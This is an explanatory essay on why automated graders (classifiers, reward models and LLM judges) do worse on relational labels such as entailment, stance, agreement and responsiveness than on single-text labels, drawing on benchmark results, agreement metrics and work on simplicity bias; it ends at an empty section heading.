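# Why automated graders are worse at judging how two texts relate than at judging one text

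## Judging one text and judging how two texts relate

An automated grader is a program that assigns labels or scores to text. AI developers use them because a language model produces far more text than people can read. Graders score a new model's answers in tests, supply the signal that steers its training, and pick out conversations for a human overseer to review. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the word for any logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance, including a check for an exact string. String checks can reject correct answers in open-ended prose, where many wordings are right, so developers use machine-learned models as graders there.

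Some labels that graders assign describe a single text, such as its topic, tone or language. Others describe how one text relates to another, such as whether a reply agrees with the message above it. We call the first kind a content judgment, which is a function of one text, f(B), and the second a relational judgment, which is a function of two, g(A, B).

Suppose text A reads "The city should close Main Street to cars", and text B, a reply, reads "Shops there lost a third of their trade last time". B is about local trade, has a flat tone, and disagrees with A. If A instead read "The city should keep Main Street open to cars", B would have the same topic and tone, because its words would be the same, but it would agree with A. In general, a judgment g is relational if there are two texts A and A′ for which g(A, B) and g(A′, B) differ.

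B contains neither "no" nor "I disagree". To reach the label, a reader has to work out that "last time" means an earlier closure, that lost trade counts against closing the street, and that A proposes to close it. The reader can't work out the last of these without A. An item is target-dependent if nobody can settle its label without reading the other text. Many items with relational labels are not target-dependent. For example, "I completely disagree with you" is enough to identify the label by itself. Researchers measure how common such items are by running a grader on only one of the two texts, which is called a partial-input baseline.

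One dataset can include both kinds of label. *TruthStance* (2026), a collection of conversations from the social network Truth Social, marks each post as argumentative if it contains a claim and at least one supporting premise, which is a content judgment. It also marks each comment as for, against or neutral towards the claim in the message it answers. Annotators had to base this second label on the comment's position and ignore its tone, sarcasm and politeness.

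### Four relations

Entailment is the relation that language processing has studied longest. In natural language inference (NLI), the grader receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the premise "Two women are hugging each other" entails "Two women are showing affection". Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, argued that an interesting inference should depend on both texts, a condition the Main Street example meets.

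Entailment is directional. *Audio Entailment* (2024), which extends the task to sound recordings, defines it so that when a premise entails a hypothesis, the reverse remains uncertain. For example, "Main Street bans all vehicles" entails "Main Street bans cars", but a street that bans cars may still allow buses. If the two sentences are swapped, the correct label becomes neutral. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) explains that in such cases the narrower statement may be true given the broader one but need not be. Contradiction holds in both directions, because if two statements cannot both be true, each rules out the other.

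A groundedness check is a practical use of entailment. It tests whether the documents an AI system retrieved support the claims in its answer, so the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. A council report showing that Main Street takings fell by a third during the last closure supports B, but a report showing that takings fell by a third across the whole region does not, even though it uses most of the same words as B.

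Stance is the position a text takes on a target, which can be for, against or neither. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates stance from sentiment because stance is anchored to a target and need not carry any emotion. The two can differ. In an example from *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), a tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat sounds alarmed, but its stance is favorable because the target is the statement that climate change is the real concern.

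Much of this research uses a fixed topic as the target A. If A is the same for every item, g(A, B) varies only with B, and a classifier can learn it as though it were a content judgment. When the target is another message, A varies too. In *MMDS-Bench*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) label replies on the social network X by how they respond to their direct parent: agrees, disagrees, elaborates, queries, stays neutral, is unrelated, or cannot be reliably classified. They note that a reply may read differently under a different parent. The parent can also matter in subtler ways than by reversing a position. In one item of *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test built on online discussion threads, the parent cites acquaintances who all run the same kind of business and all report a decline. The correct reply uses the same kind of evidence to reach the opposite verdict, citing owners in other lines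 of business whose results have held up.

Much of the advice in annotation guides is about separating stance from manner. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) grades agreement between AI systems on four levels and reserves the strongest for overall endorsement or rejection, however polite or forceful the wording. The rules in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) go further, saying that praise, paraphrase or a shared verdict on the statement under debate is not enough by itself to show that one speaker has adopted another's view. Agreement is the least directional of the four relations, since two people who hold the same view agree with each other. But it still has a direction when used to label a reply, because B responds to A, while whoever wrote A may never have seen B.

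Endorsing a claim means putting it forward as one's own view rather than quoting, reporting or rejecting it. "The traders' association says that closures ruin shops" reports a claim, while "Closures ruin shops, as the traders' association keeps telling the council" endorses it. Endorsement runs from a text to a particular claim, so a text can express an opinion without endorsing that claim. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), one model writes replies that are supposed to argue for a given answer to a survey question, and a second model, which sees the intended answer, checks them. Without that answer, the checker could tell that a reply was opinionated, which is a content judgment, but not that it endorsed the intended view.

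Responsiveness is whether an answer gives what the question asked for. "Shops there lost a third of their trade last time" answers "What did the last closure do to the shops?" but not "When would the closure begin?", though it is on topic for both. This relation is also directional. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests it in a section called Focus. The researchers used a language model to alter real users' prompts slightly, which produced answers that are off-topic or unresponsive to the original prompt. The grader has to pick the one good answer out of four.

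### Three kinds of grader

A trained classifier learns from labeled examples. It takes one text, or two for a relational task, and outputs one label from a fixed list. The typical NLI classifier that Poliak and colleagues describe turns the premise and the hypothesis into vectors (lists of numbers) and predicts the label from both. Researchers and platforms use classifiers to track opinion, trace rumors and moderate content. Once trained, classifiers can label many texts with little compute, but Pangtey and colleagues report that they depend heavily on labeled data and often do worse on targets absent from that data.

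A reward model takes in a prompt x and a response y and puts out a single number, r(x, y), that stands for the quality of the response. Its training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. As Malik and colleagues set out, training fits the scores so that the probability of y₁ being the better response equals

exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

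Only the difference between the two scores affects this probability, so a score means little on its own. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to produce answers that score higher. They also use them to filter data and to choose the best of several candidate answers. Formally, r is a function of two texts, and a reward model that ignored x could not distinguish a responsive answer from a good answer to some other question.

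An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model instructed to grade. Given a rubric and the texts in the prompt, it can output a label, a score or a written explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the common formats: the judge scores one response, picks the better of two, or rates a response against a reference answer. OpenAI's *Graders* documents a service built around comparison with reference answers, which returned a grade between 0 and 1 for evaluation and fine-tuning. OpenAI is now phasing it out. When a judge picks the better of two responses, the comparison is mostly a way to collect judgments, and the relation of interest is still the one between each response and the prompt.

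### Measuring a grader

Accuracy is the share of items on which the grader's label matches the reference label, which usually comes from people. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If nine in ten replies disagree with the post they respond to, a grader that always answers "disagree" is 90 percent accurate without comparing the texts.

Macro-F1 guards against this. For each label, precision is how often the grader is correct when it uses that label, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely. On the seven labels of Ding and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) reached 79.9 percent accuracy but a macro-F1 of 42.2.

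Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive items a grader labels correctly and the share of negative items it labels correctly, so chance is 0.5. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two graders on 1,000 responses, of which 83 break a rule. The first grader catches 63 of the 83 and wrongly flags 133 other responses. The second catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second scores higher on accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and macro-F1 (0.71 against 0.68), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy because of what happens when a grader compares two models. The difference it measures between their rates of rule-breaking is the true difference multiplied by a factor equal to the grader's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. That factor is 0.61 for the first grader and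 0.49 for the second, so the second shrinks real differences more.

Cohen's kappa asks how far two labelers agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each labeler assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. A kappa of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests and agree on 70. One uses "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. If both people labeled 95 percent of the utterances as statements, chance agreement would be 90.5 percent, and an observed agreement of 90 percent would be slightly below chance.

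LLM judges show the same drop from raw agreement to kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 of them on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers compared by experts. The judge with the highest kappa matched the experts 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, since 85 percent agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties. Norman and colleagues also attribute the size of the drop to the benchmark's balanced labels. This seems backwards, because when labelers use the labels at the same rates, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are equally common.

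Collot and colleagues oppose any use of kappa for choosing judges, because it falls towards zero when one label is rare and because correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. For relational labels, the truth is seldom known in that sense. The reference label is another reader's opinion, and kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels without assuming that either is correct.

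### Labels near the border

Some labels that seem to describe one text can't be assigned without reading another. Whether a post is toxic can depend on the message it replies to. For example, "They should all be put down" is a harsh opinion under a message about rabid dogs and a call for murder under a message about refugees. Tone can also depend on what came before. Song and colleagues give the example of "Yeah, right", which may be sincere agreement or a sarcastic dismissal.

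Factual accuracy is a similar case, because B alone can't settle whether the shops lost a third of their trade. A grader that has the sales records can compare B with them, and the task becomes grounding. An LLM judge without the records still has to compare B with a second body of text, which is whatever it absorbed in training. Nobody can inspect that text, and it may be wrong. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a reference answer for factual tasks on which the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable. Whether a label concerns one text or the relation between two therefore depends on whether a different A could change the answer, and the label's name is a poor guide to this.

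### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that automated graders are worse at judging how two texts relate than at judging the content of one text. No study has yet measured this gap across all four relations, and graders handle some relational tasks well. Several things could explain the gap. Training data may let a grader guess the label from one text alone. Graders may mistake shared wording, or the mere mention of a claim, for agreement. Reward models may respond more to an answer's general quality than to its fit with the prompt. Grading set-ups may leave out the other text or never call for an explicit comparison. Some of the gap may also come from the task itself, since people disagree about these labels too.

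## How large the gap is, and how much of it people share

The cleanest test of the hypothesis would have the same graders judge the same texts for both content and relation, and Ding and colleagues come closest to running it. Their benchmark of replies on X contains 3,482 pairs, with at least one image in each message. For 800 of the pairs, 12 models had to explain what the parent post meant, what the reply meant and how the reply responded to the parent, in at most 50 words each, before choosing one of seven labels. Three LLM judges scored every explanation from 1 to 5. The parent and reply scores stand in for content judgments because each concerns a single message, while the relation score covers how the two messages fit together.

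| Model | Parent | Reply | Relation | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.92 | 4.89 | 4.33 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.92 | 4.87 | 4.32 | 71% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.89 | 4.80 | 4.04 | 65% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 4.69 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 48% |
| Ministral3-8B | 4.42 | 4.12 | 2.80 | 35% |
| Average of all 12 | 4.70 | 4.55 | 3.57 | 53% |

All 12 models scored lowest on the relation, and the gap tended to be smaller in stronger models. The relation score was below the average of the other two scores by about 0.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.5 for Ministral3-8B, a small open model.

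The judges saw the correct label and a reference explanation before they scored anything, so these figures don't measure the gap directly. A judge that knows the reply agrees with the parent will mark down an explanation of why it disagrees. When a model chose the right label, its relation score averaged 4.81, almost the same as its scores for the parent (4.87) and the reply (4.83). When it chose the wrong label, the relation score fell to 2.20. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from wrong labels, and the relation score largely repeats the accuracy figure.

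The parent and reply scores in those wrong cases averaged 4.51 and 4.24, so models that misjudged the relation had mostly described each message well. But the reply score was 0.6 lower than in the correct cases, which suggests that some relational errors start as misreadings of the reply.

The three scales may also not be comparable, because nothing in the design ensures that a 4 for a summary is as good as a 4 for a relation. A summary of a post can leave out a visual cue and still be mostly right, whereas the label usually determines whether an account of the relation is right. The judges' scores reflect this difference, with an average correlation between judges of 0.62 for the parent, 0.68 for the reply and 0.92 for the relation. Three people who scored 600 of the outputs showed a similar pattern (0.66, 0.71 and 0.88).

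Some evidence that doesn't depend on the judges comes from annotators, who marked each pair for five sources of difficulty, including images that are hard to interpret and relations that take several steps or outside context to work out. Difficult relations occurred in 62.3 percent of all pairs but in 70.6 percent of the models' errors, a difference of 8.3 points. For difficult images, the difference was 4.9 points. In the 800-pair subset, the differences were 14.1 points for relations and 8.5 for images. Errors were therefore more strongly associated with difficult relations than with difficult images, although the sources of difficulty often occurred together and their effects are hard to separate.

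On the full benchmark, the models' accuracy ranged from 43.3 to 79.9 percent. A grader that always answered "agrees" would have scored 44.1 percent, the share of replies that agree with the parent, and beaten Ministral3-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro-F1 is low because rare labels, such as "neutral" with 14 examples and "queries" with five, pull the average down. Its F1 was 85 on agreement and 87 on disagreement, which together cover 87 percent of the pairs.

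### Topic and stance in the news

In *Gaging LLMs’ strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis*, Puschmann and Meyer (2026) compared topic and stance labels on German news. In one content task, the grader decides whether a text is political, and in another, whether it concerns a given issue, such as inflation or the invasion of Ukraine. In the stance task, the grader decides whether a paragraph supports, opposes or is neutral towards a national speed limit, mandatory heat pumps or climate protest groups. The graders were three LLMs and two smaller classifiers. Puschmann and Meyer fine-tuned one classifier, SetFit, separately for each task and applied the other, an NLI model, without any training on these tasks.

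Accuracy was 85 to 91 percent on political content, 85 to 88 percent on issues and 50 to 76 percent on stance. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which partly corrects for the different numbers of labels. The last row gives agreement among the human coders as Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for any number of coders.

| | Political or not | Issue | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
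| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| SetFit classifier | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| NLI-based classifier | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Human coders (alpha) | 0.83 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.54 to 0.62 |

Every grader did worse on stance than on political content, but the classifiers dropped much more than the LLMs. Kappa fell by between 0.08 and 0.18 for the LLMs and by about 0.4 for the two classifiers. SetFit had been the best grader of political content. Its drop may be partly due to a lack of examples, since the stance data contained only 264 paragraphs, compared with 944 texts for political content.

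The LLMs in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the absolute figures are weak evidence about current models. The stance task is also an easy test of relational judgment, because its targets were a handful of fixed topics, which a grader can learn much like content labels. The drop might have been larger if the target had changed from item to item, as it does in a conversation.

### Finding arguments and linking them

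Argument mining offers another comparison, because a system must find the claims and premises in a text and then work out which of them support or attack which others. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, built such a system from a series of LLM prompts and first tested it on 42 short arguments from a textbook. It identified the main conclusion in 92.5 percent of them. In arguments where it had found at least two of the textbook's components, it got 80.6 percent of the links between components right.

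They then ran it on two standard datasets, one of medical abstracts and one of student essays, and the results were poor. On the essays, F1 was 33 for finding components and below 1 for relations. When the researchers supplied the correct components, relation F1 rose from 19 to 46 on the abstracts and from 0.3 to 23 on the essays. They conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the right stretches of text, rather than classifying components or relations, because the scoring accepted only exact matches.

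This counts against the hypothesis, because marking where a claim begins and ends involves no judgment about how it relates to other claims. But the gap remains even when the correct components are supplied. The system's F1 for classifying them was then 62 on the abstracts and 63 on the essays, well above its scores for relations. An earlier system by other researchers, which had to find the components itself, also scored higher on components than on relations, with 65 against 39 on the abstracts and 76 against 55 on the essays.

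The comparison is imperfect because component labels are also partly relational. Whether a sentence is a premise or a claim depends on what it does for other sentences. In this system the labels were entirely relational, because the researchers derived them from the finished graph. The root became the major claim, anything attached directly to it became a claim, and everything else became a premise.

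Much of the difficulty with relations also lay in finding the related pairs. On the abstracts, F1 was 51.5 for detecting that two components are linked and 46.2 for detecting the link and naming its type. On the essays, the two figures were almost identical (22.9 and 22.7). Once the system had found a link, it usually named the type correctly. Rare types seem to have been an exception, since macro-F1 on the abstracts was only 23. A grader that receives a post and its reply doesn't have to search for the pair, so low scores in argument mining probably overstate the trouble it would have.

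### Relational tasks that graders handle well

In some comparisons, models do better on tasks that mostly involve two texts than on tasks that mostly involve one. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven LLMs on 46 tasks about arguments, grouped by skill. Most of the perspective tasks involve two texts, such as judging whether a conclusion is for or against a topic, or how similar two arguments are. Most of the quality tasks involve one text, and ask how good, reasonable or controversial an argument is. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged a macro-F1 of 0.66 on perspective and 0.48 on quality. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.62 and 0.42, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.59 and 0.42. If relations were generally harder to judge, we would expect the perspective scores to be lower.

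The groups overlap somewhat, because three of the quality tasks ask which of two texts is better and so also involve a comparison. But these were among the easier quality tasks, at least for Llama 3.3 70B. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 0.54 to 0.62 on them and 0.09 to 0.41 on the tasks that present a single argument or claim.

Its best result on any quality or reasoning task was also on a relational one. In warrant identification, the grader reads an argument and chooses which of two unstated assumptions would connect its reason to its claim. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.91 on this task with examples in the prompt, but 0.26 on sorting single arguments into seven types of reasoning.

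Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, report a similarly high score for stance. They gave GPT-5.2 a thesis and an argument from an online debate portal and asked whether the argument was for or against the thesis. The model was right 91.9 percent of the time. Because the thesis varied from item to item, this task is closer to a true relational judgment than judging stance on a fixed topic. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used the thesis, since many arguments may reveal their side without it.

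Together, these results rule out a simple version of the hypothesis, that any label involving two texts is harder than any label involving one. LLMs can be better at identifying which side an argument takes than at judging how reasonable it is.

### Other differences between the tasks

Tasks with relational labels often differ from tasks with content labels in ways that would lower any grader's score, such as the number of labels. Guessing is right half the time with two equally common labels and a third of the time with three, and each extra label adds another distinction to get wrong. Pietroń and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 on a collection of sentences about eight topics, including abortion and nuclear energy, with the labels "for", "against" and "no argument". Accuracy was 78.0 percent, 14 points lower than on the debate portals. The most common error across the models was treating a neutral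 sentence as an argument.

The graders most often went wrong in deciding whether a sentence argues for anything, which is close to a content judgment, so the relation between an argument and its topic explains little of this drop. The two collections also differ in other ways, such as where the theses came from. The debate portals supplied a thesis for each argument, while the researchers had to supply one for each topic in the other collection. Still, a comparison between a two-way content label and a three-way stance label, like the one in Puschmann and Meyer, will include some of this effect. Kappa doesn't remove it, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the extra boundary between labels.

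Class balance can shift scores in either direction, as the results on MMDS-Bench show, and a grader's preference for one label adds to the problem. The 12 models that Ding and colleagues tested answered "disagrees" on 79.3 percent of disagreeing replies, but also on 39.6 percent of agreeing ones. This lean towards "disagrees" would raise their scores on a set of mostly disagreeing replies and lower them on a set of mostly agreeing ones. Ajjour and colleagues found a stronger lean in Mistral-22B, which answered "better" rather than "worse" on 89 percent of the items in the pairwise quality tasks. This kind of error lowers relational scores, but graders can favour one answer with any type of label.

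Two texts are also longer than one, and a longer text has more pairs of components that might be related. A text with n components has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, which is 20 for five components and 380 for twenty. The results of Pirozelli and colleagues fit this. When given the correct components, the system classified them equally well in short medical abstracts and much longer essays, but its relation F1 was half as high on the essays. The researchers also give length as the likely reason for the better results on the abstracts. The effect of length is hard to separate from the difficulty of judging relations here, because length lowers performance by increasing the number of possible relations.

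The choice of items can also widen the gap. For political content and issues, Puschmann and Meyer tested the graders only on texts whose coders had all agreed, which removed the 56 hardest of the 1,000 texts in the political sample. For stance, they used the majority vote of five coders and so kept the disputed paragraphs. Their graders therefore faced easy items on the content tasks and the full range on stance. None of these studies isolates the effect of the relation, because none uses content and relational labels that apply to the same texts and match in number, balance and difficulty for people.

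### Whether people disagree more about relations

If people also find relational labels harder, part of the gap comes from the task itself and would remain even with a perfect grader. People clearly did find them harder in the German news data. The coders' alpha was 0.83 for political content and at least 0.80 for every issue, but only 0.57 for stance towards protest groups, 0.62 for the speed limit and 0.54 for heat pumps. Going by these figures, the coders' alpha fell by about 0.25 on average between political content and stance, a larger drop than for any of the three LLMs.

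On stance, the LLMs' kappa with the majority vote (0.58 to 0.64) was about the same as the coders' agreement with one another. On political content, the LLMs reached only 0.72 to 0.77 on texts where all five coders had agreed. Relative to human agreement, then, the LLMs were no weaker on stance, and if anything they fell further short on political content. This comparison somewhat overstates how well the LLMs did, because a majority vote is steadier than any single coder and so easier to match. The two classifiers' kappas on stance, 0.43 and 0.26, were well below the level of human agreement, and disagreement among people can't explain that gap.

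The best comparison for entailment and contradiction comes from Hebrew. In *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) built a large NLI dataset by converting existing Hebrew data, such as questions with answers and articles with summaries. Two native speakers labeled 315 of the pairs without seeing the dataset's labels. They agreed on 84.5 percent of the pairs that both could label, a kappa of 0.76. Two small commercial LLMs then labeled the same pairs, and both agreed less with the annotator who was closer to the dataset's labels than the other annotator did. Their kappa with that annotator was 0.65 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 0.57 for GPT-5.4 mini.

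The disagreement was mostly about one label. For each dataset label, the table shows the share of pairs that a judge labeled the same way.

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.46 |

On entailment, the LLMs were as good as the people. On contradiction, all four judges did worse, and the LLMs did worst. However, some of the contradiction labels are doubtful. The researchers created contradictions by changing a detail in a statement that follows from the premise, and a separate LLM checked the results. In one published example, inflation reached 66 percent in 1952 according to the premise and in 1949 according to the hypothesis. The pair is labeled a contradiction, but both statements can be true, so a careful reader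 could well answer "neutral". In 5.5 to 27 percent of the contradictions, depending on the source, the premise never mentions the detail that was changed. The low scores in the last column therefore reflect both the judges' errors and errors in the reference labels.

People and LLMs also tended to have trouble with the same material. On pairs made from a set of questions and answers, both annotators and both LLMs matched the dataset at least 90 percent of the time. On pairs made from one set of summaries, where the premise is a whole article or document, the annotators matched it 75 and 87 percent of the time and the LLMs 65 and 64 percent. Agreement with the dataset fell for both groups on these longer texts, but it fell more for the LLMs.

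People don't always agree more on content labels than on relation labels, however. In MMDS-Bench, annotators had a kappa of 0.74 on the seven relation labels, 0.72 on whether a reply was sarcastic or otherwise non-literal, and 0.64 on whether the parent post lacked a clear claim, target or tone. The last two are yes-or-no judgments, largely about a single message. Their kappas aren't strictly comparable with the kappa for a seven-way label, but they give no evidence that the relation was harder for people to judge.

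At the label frequencies of the full benchmark, a kappa of 0.74 would correspond to raw agreement between annotators of about 84 percent. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers measured agreement on a subset chosen to cover all the labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, matched the final labels on 79.9 percent of the pairs, which is not far from the rate at which one annotator matches another. The average model matched them on 58 percent. Human disagreement could therefore account for most of the best model's errors but only a minority of the typical model's.

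### Items with several defensible labels

Two annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because the item supports more than one answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these cases with a model borrowed from survey research. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

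Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j is error due to the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency and σ_ijt is temporary noise, such as fatigue. "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" has a high β because the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage can talk. The researchers found evidence of all three sources of error in a set of NLI labels. They also extend the model to tasks where the true label can differ between annotators, so two people can disagree without either being wrong.

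Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied 3,113 NLI items, each labeled by 100 people. One item pairs the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" with the hypothesis "Some Tourist Information offices are very unhelpful". Of the 100 people, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. All three labels make some sense. Strictly, the premise leaves the hypothesis open, which supports neutral. But "can be" hints that some offices aren't helpful, which supports entailment, and a reader who takes the premise as general praise will see a contradiction.

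Choi found that the formal structure of the sentences explains only a few percent of the variation in disagreement, which suggests that people don't disagree mainly because they slip on logical words such as "not", "every" and "only". The tourist-office hypothesis contains none of the trigger words that reverse or block an inference. Choi also cites earlier work in which disagreement persisted as researchers added annotators, which one wouldn't expect if it came from random slips. All the items in the study come from a pool that an earlier project had selected for low agreement, so they can't be used to estimate how common such disagreement is in NLI as a whole.

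When a test forces a single label on items like these, it distorts the measured accuracy of a grader. Let p_k be the share of readers who choose label k. A grader that always gives the most popular label will match a randomly chosen reader with probability max p_k. A grader that behaves exactly like a randomly chosen reader will match another one with probability

Σ p_k².

For the tourist-office item, these probabilities are 0.49 and 0.37. For another of Choi's items, on which the readers split 80, 13 and 7, they are 0.80 and 0.66. The grader that behaves like a person scores 29 points lower on the tourist-office item, even though it reflects human judgment equally well on both.

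Using the majority vote as the reference label can still rank graders in the wrong order. Suppose readers split 49, 25 and 26 percent on every item in a test, with "neutral" in the lead. A grader that always answered "neutral" without reading anything would score 100 percent, while one that reproduced the readers' split would score 49 percent. If readers split more evenly on relational items than on content items, the same distortion will make a grader that matches people equally well on both appear worse at the relational ones.

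Results from Pietroń and colleagues suggest that doubtful labels explain about a fifth of GPT-5.2's apparent errors in labeling sentences about abortion. The model's answers differed from the reference labels on 442 of 2,000 sentences, and the researchers had an annotator label those 442 again. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline. The new label matched the model's answer in 87 cases, and the annotator still judged the model to be wrong in the other 355. Accepting the new labels would raise the model's accuracy from about 78 to 82 percent. That figure may still be too high, because the researchers didn't recheck the sentences on which the model and the reference labels agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

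## Entailment and stance labels that one text gives away

Doubtful reference labels make graders look worse than they are. When one text alone reveals the label, graders can look better than they are, because they can get it right without comparing the two texts.

Information theory offers a way to say how much each text contributes. The mutual information I(Y; B) is the number of bits by which knowing text B reduces uncertainty about the label Y, averaged over a set of items. By the chain rule, the two texts together provide

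I(Y; A, B) = I(Y; B) + I(Y; A | B).

The first term on the right is the information B gives by itself, and the second is the information A adds once B is known. A grader can learn all the information in the first term without learning any in the second.

How the information splits depends on the dataset as well as the relation. Suppose a test pairs each reply about Main Street with two posts, one for closing the street and one for keeping it open. Every reply that takes a side agrees with one post and disagrees with the other, so B alone gives no information about the label, and all the information is in the second term. If every reply instead answers the same post, A never changes and the second term is zero.

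Most datasets lie somewhere in between. Take a test with two equally common labels, where a grader can label 70 percent of the items from B alone with 95 percent accuracy and can only guess on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815.

This grader scores 81.5 percent without reading A, and it is at chance on every item that needs A. If the two texts together determine every label, they provide one bit of information per item. B alone provides about half a bit, which is enough to reach 81.5 percent.

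The shortcut raises the relational score in a test like this, so comparing that score with the score on a content task will understate how much worse the grader is at judging how two texts relate. If B gives away the label for only 30 percent of the items in actual use, the same grader's accuracy falls to 63.5 percent.

### Why training finds one-text cues first

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, which is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied it with datasets in which several features of differing complexity predicted the label. In one dataset, every image combined a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car or a handwritten one with a photograph of a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. After training, the researchers swapped one half at random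 between images. Scrambling the digits reduced the networks to chance, while scrambling the photographs made almost no difference, so the networks had learned to ignore the photographs. In some of the synthetic datasets, the networks relied on the simple feature even though it allowed at most 95 percent accuracy and the complex features allowed 100 percent. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) explains such cases by separating how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that ease of extraction can outweigh predictive power.

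A give-away word such as "nobody" in a hypothesis points to contradiction whatever the premise is, whereas the clash between "hiking in the wilderness" and "in the living room" shows up only when the two texts are compared. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, learn interactions among a few tokens (words or parts of words) before interactions among many. They didn't study pairs of texts, but their result makes it likely that a transformer will learn single-word cues before it learns to compare a premise with a hypothesis. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) points out that, as a consequence, a language model's training loss falls as soon as it learns one usable feature, such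 as a familiar phrase or a topic, even if it hasn't learned anything deeper. A low loss is therefore weak evidence that a grader compares its texts.

A grader that learns one-text cues first can still learn more complex features later. In the study by Rende and colleagues, the transformers went on to learn more complex interactions after they had learned what they could from the simple ones. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as compression, in which a complex rule takes more bits to describe and is worth learning only if it saves at least as many bits in describing the labels. The saving grows with the amount of data while the length of the rule's description stays the same, so learners move on to complex features as the data increase. On this account, a grader trained on a few hundred pairs is more likely to keep relying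 on one-text cues than a grader trained on half a million, provided that the larger set has enough items on which the cues fail.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) suggests how a minority of such items can have a large effect. Once a model labels the easy items confidently, it learns little more from them, and most further learning comes from the items that contradict the shortcut. With the usual training loss, the error signal from an item is proportional to the probability that the grader gives to the wrong label. In the 81.5 percent example, if the grader gives 95 percent to whatever label B suggests, and 50 percent to each label when B suggests nothing, the items that need A make up 30 percent of the data but produce about 70 percent of the remaining error signal. Whether a model can use that signal depends on its capacity, and *When Data Imbalance Helps* makes the claim only for capable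 models.

It is also uncertain whether networks favor simple patterns because they are simple. *Position* (2026) notes that networks may instead favor patterns that are frequent in the training data, and simple patterns may happen to be the frequent ones. Both accounts predict much the same thing for graders, because a word like "nobody" recurs in hundreds of pairs, while a particular combination of premise and hypothesis hardly ever recurs.

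### How crowd workers gave labels away

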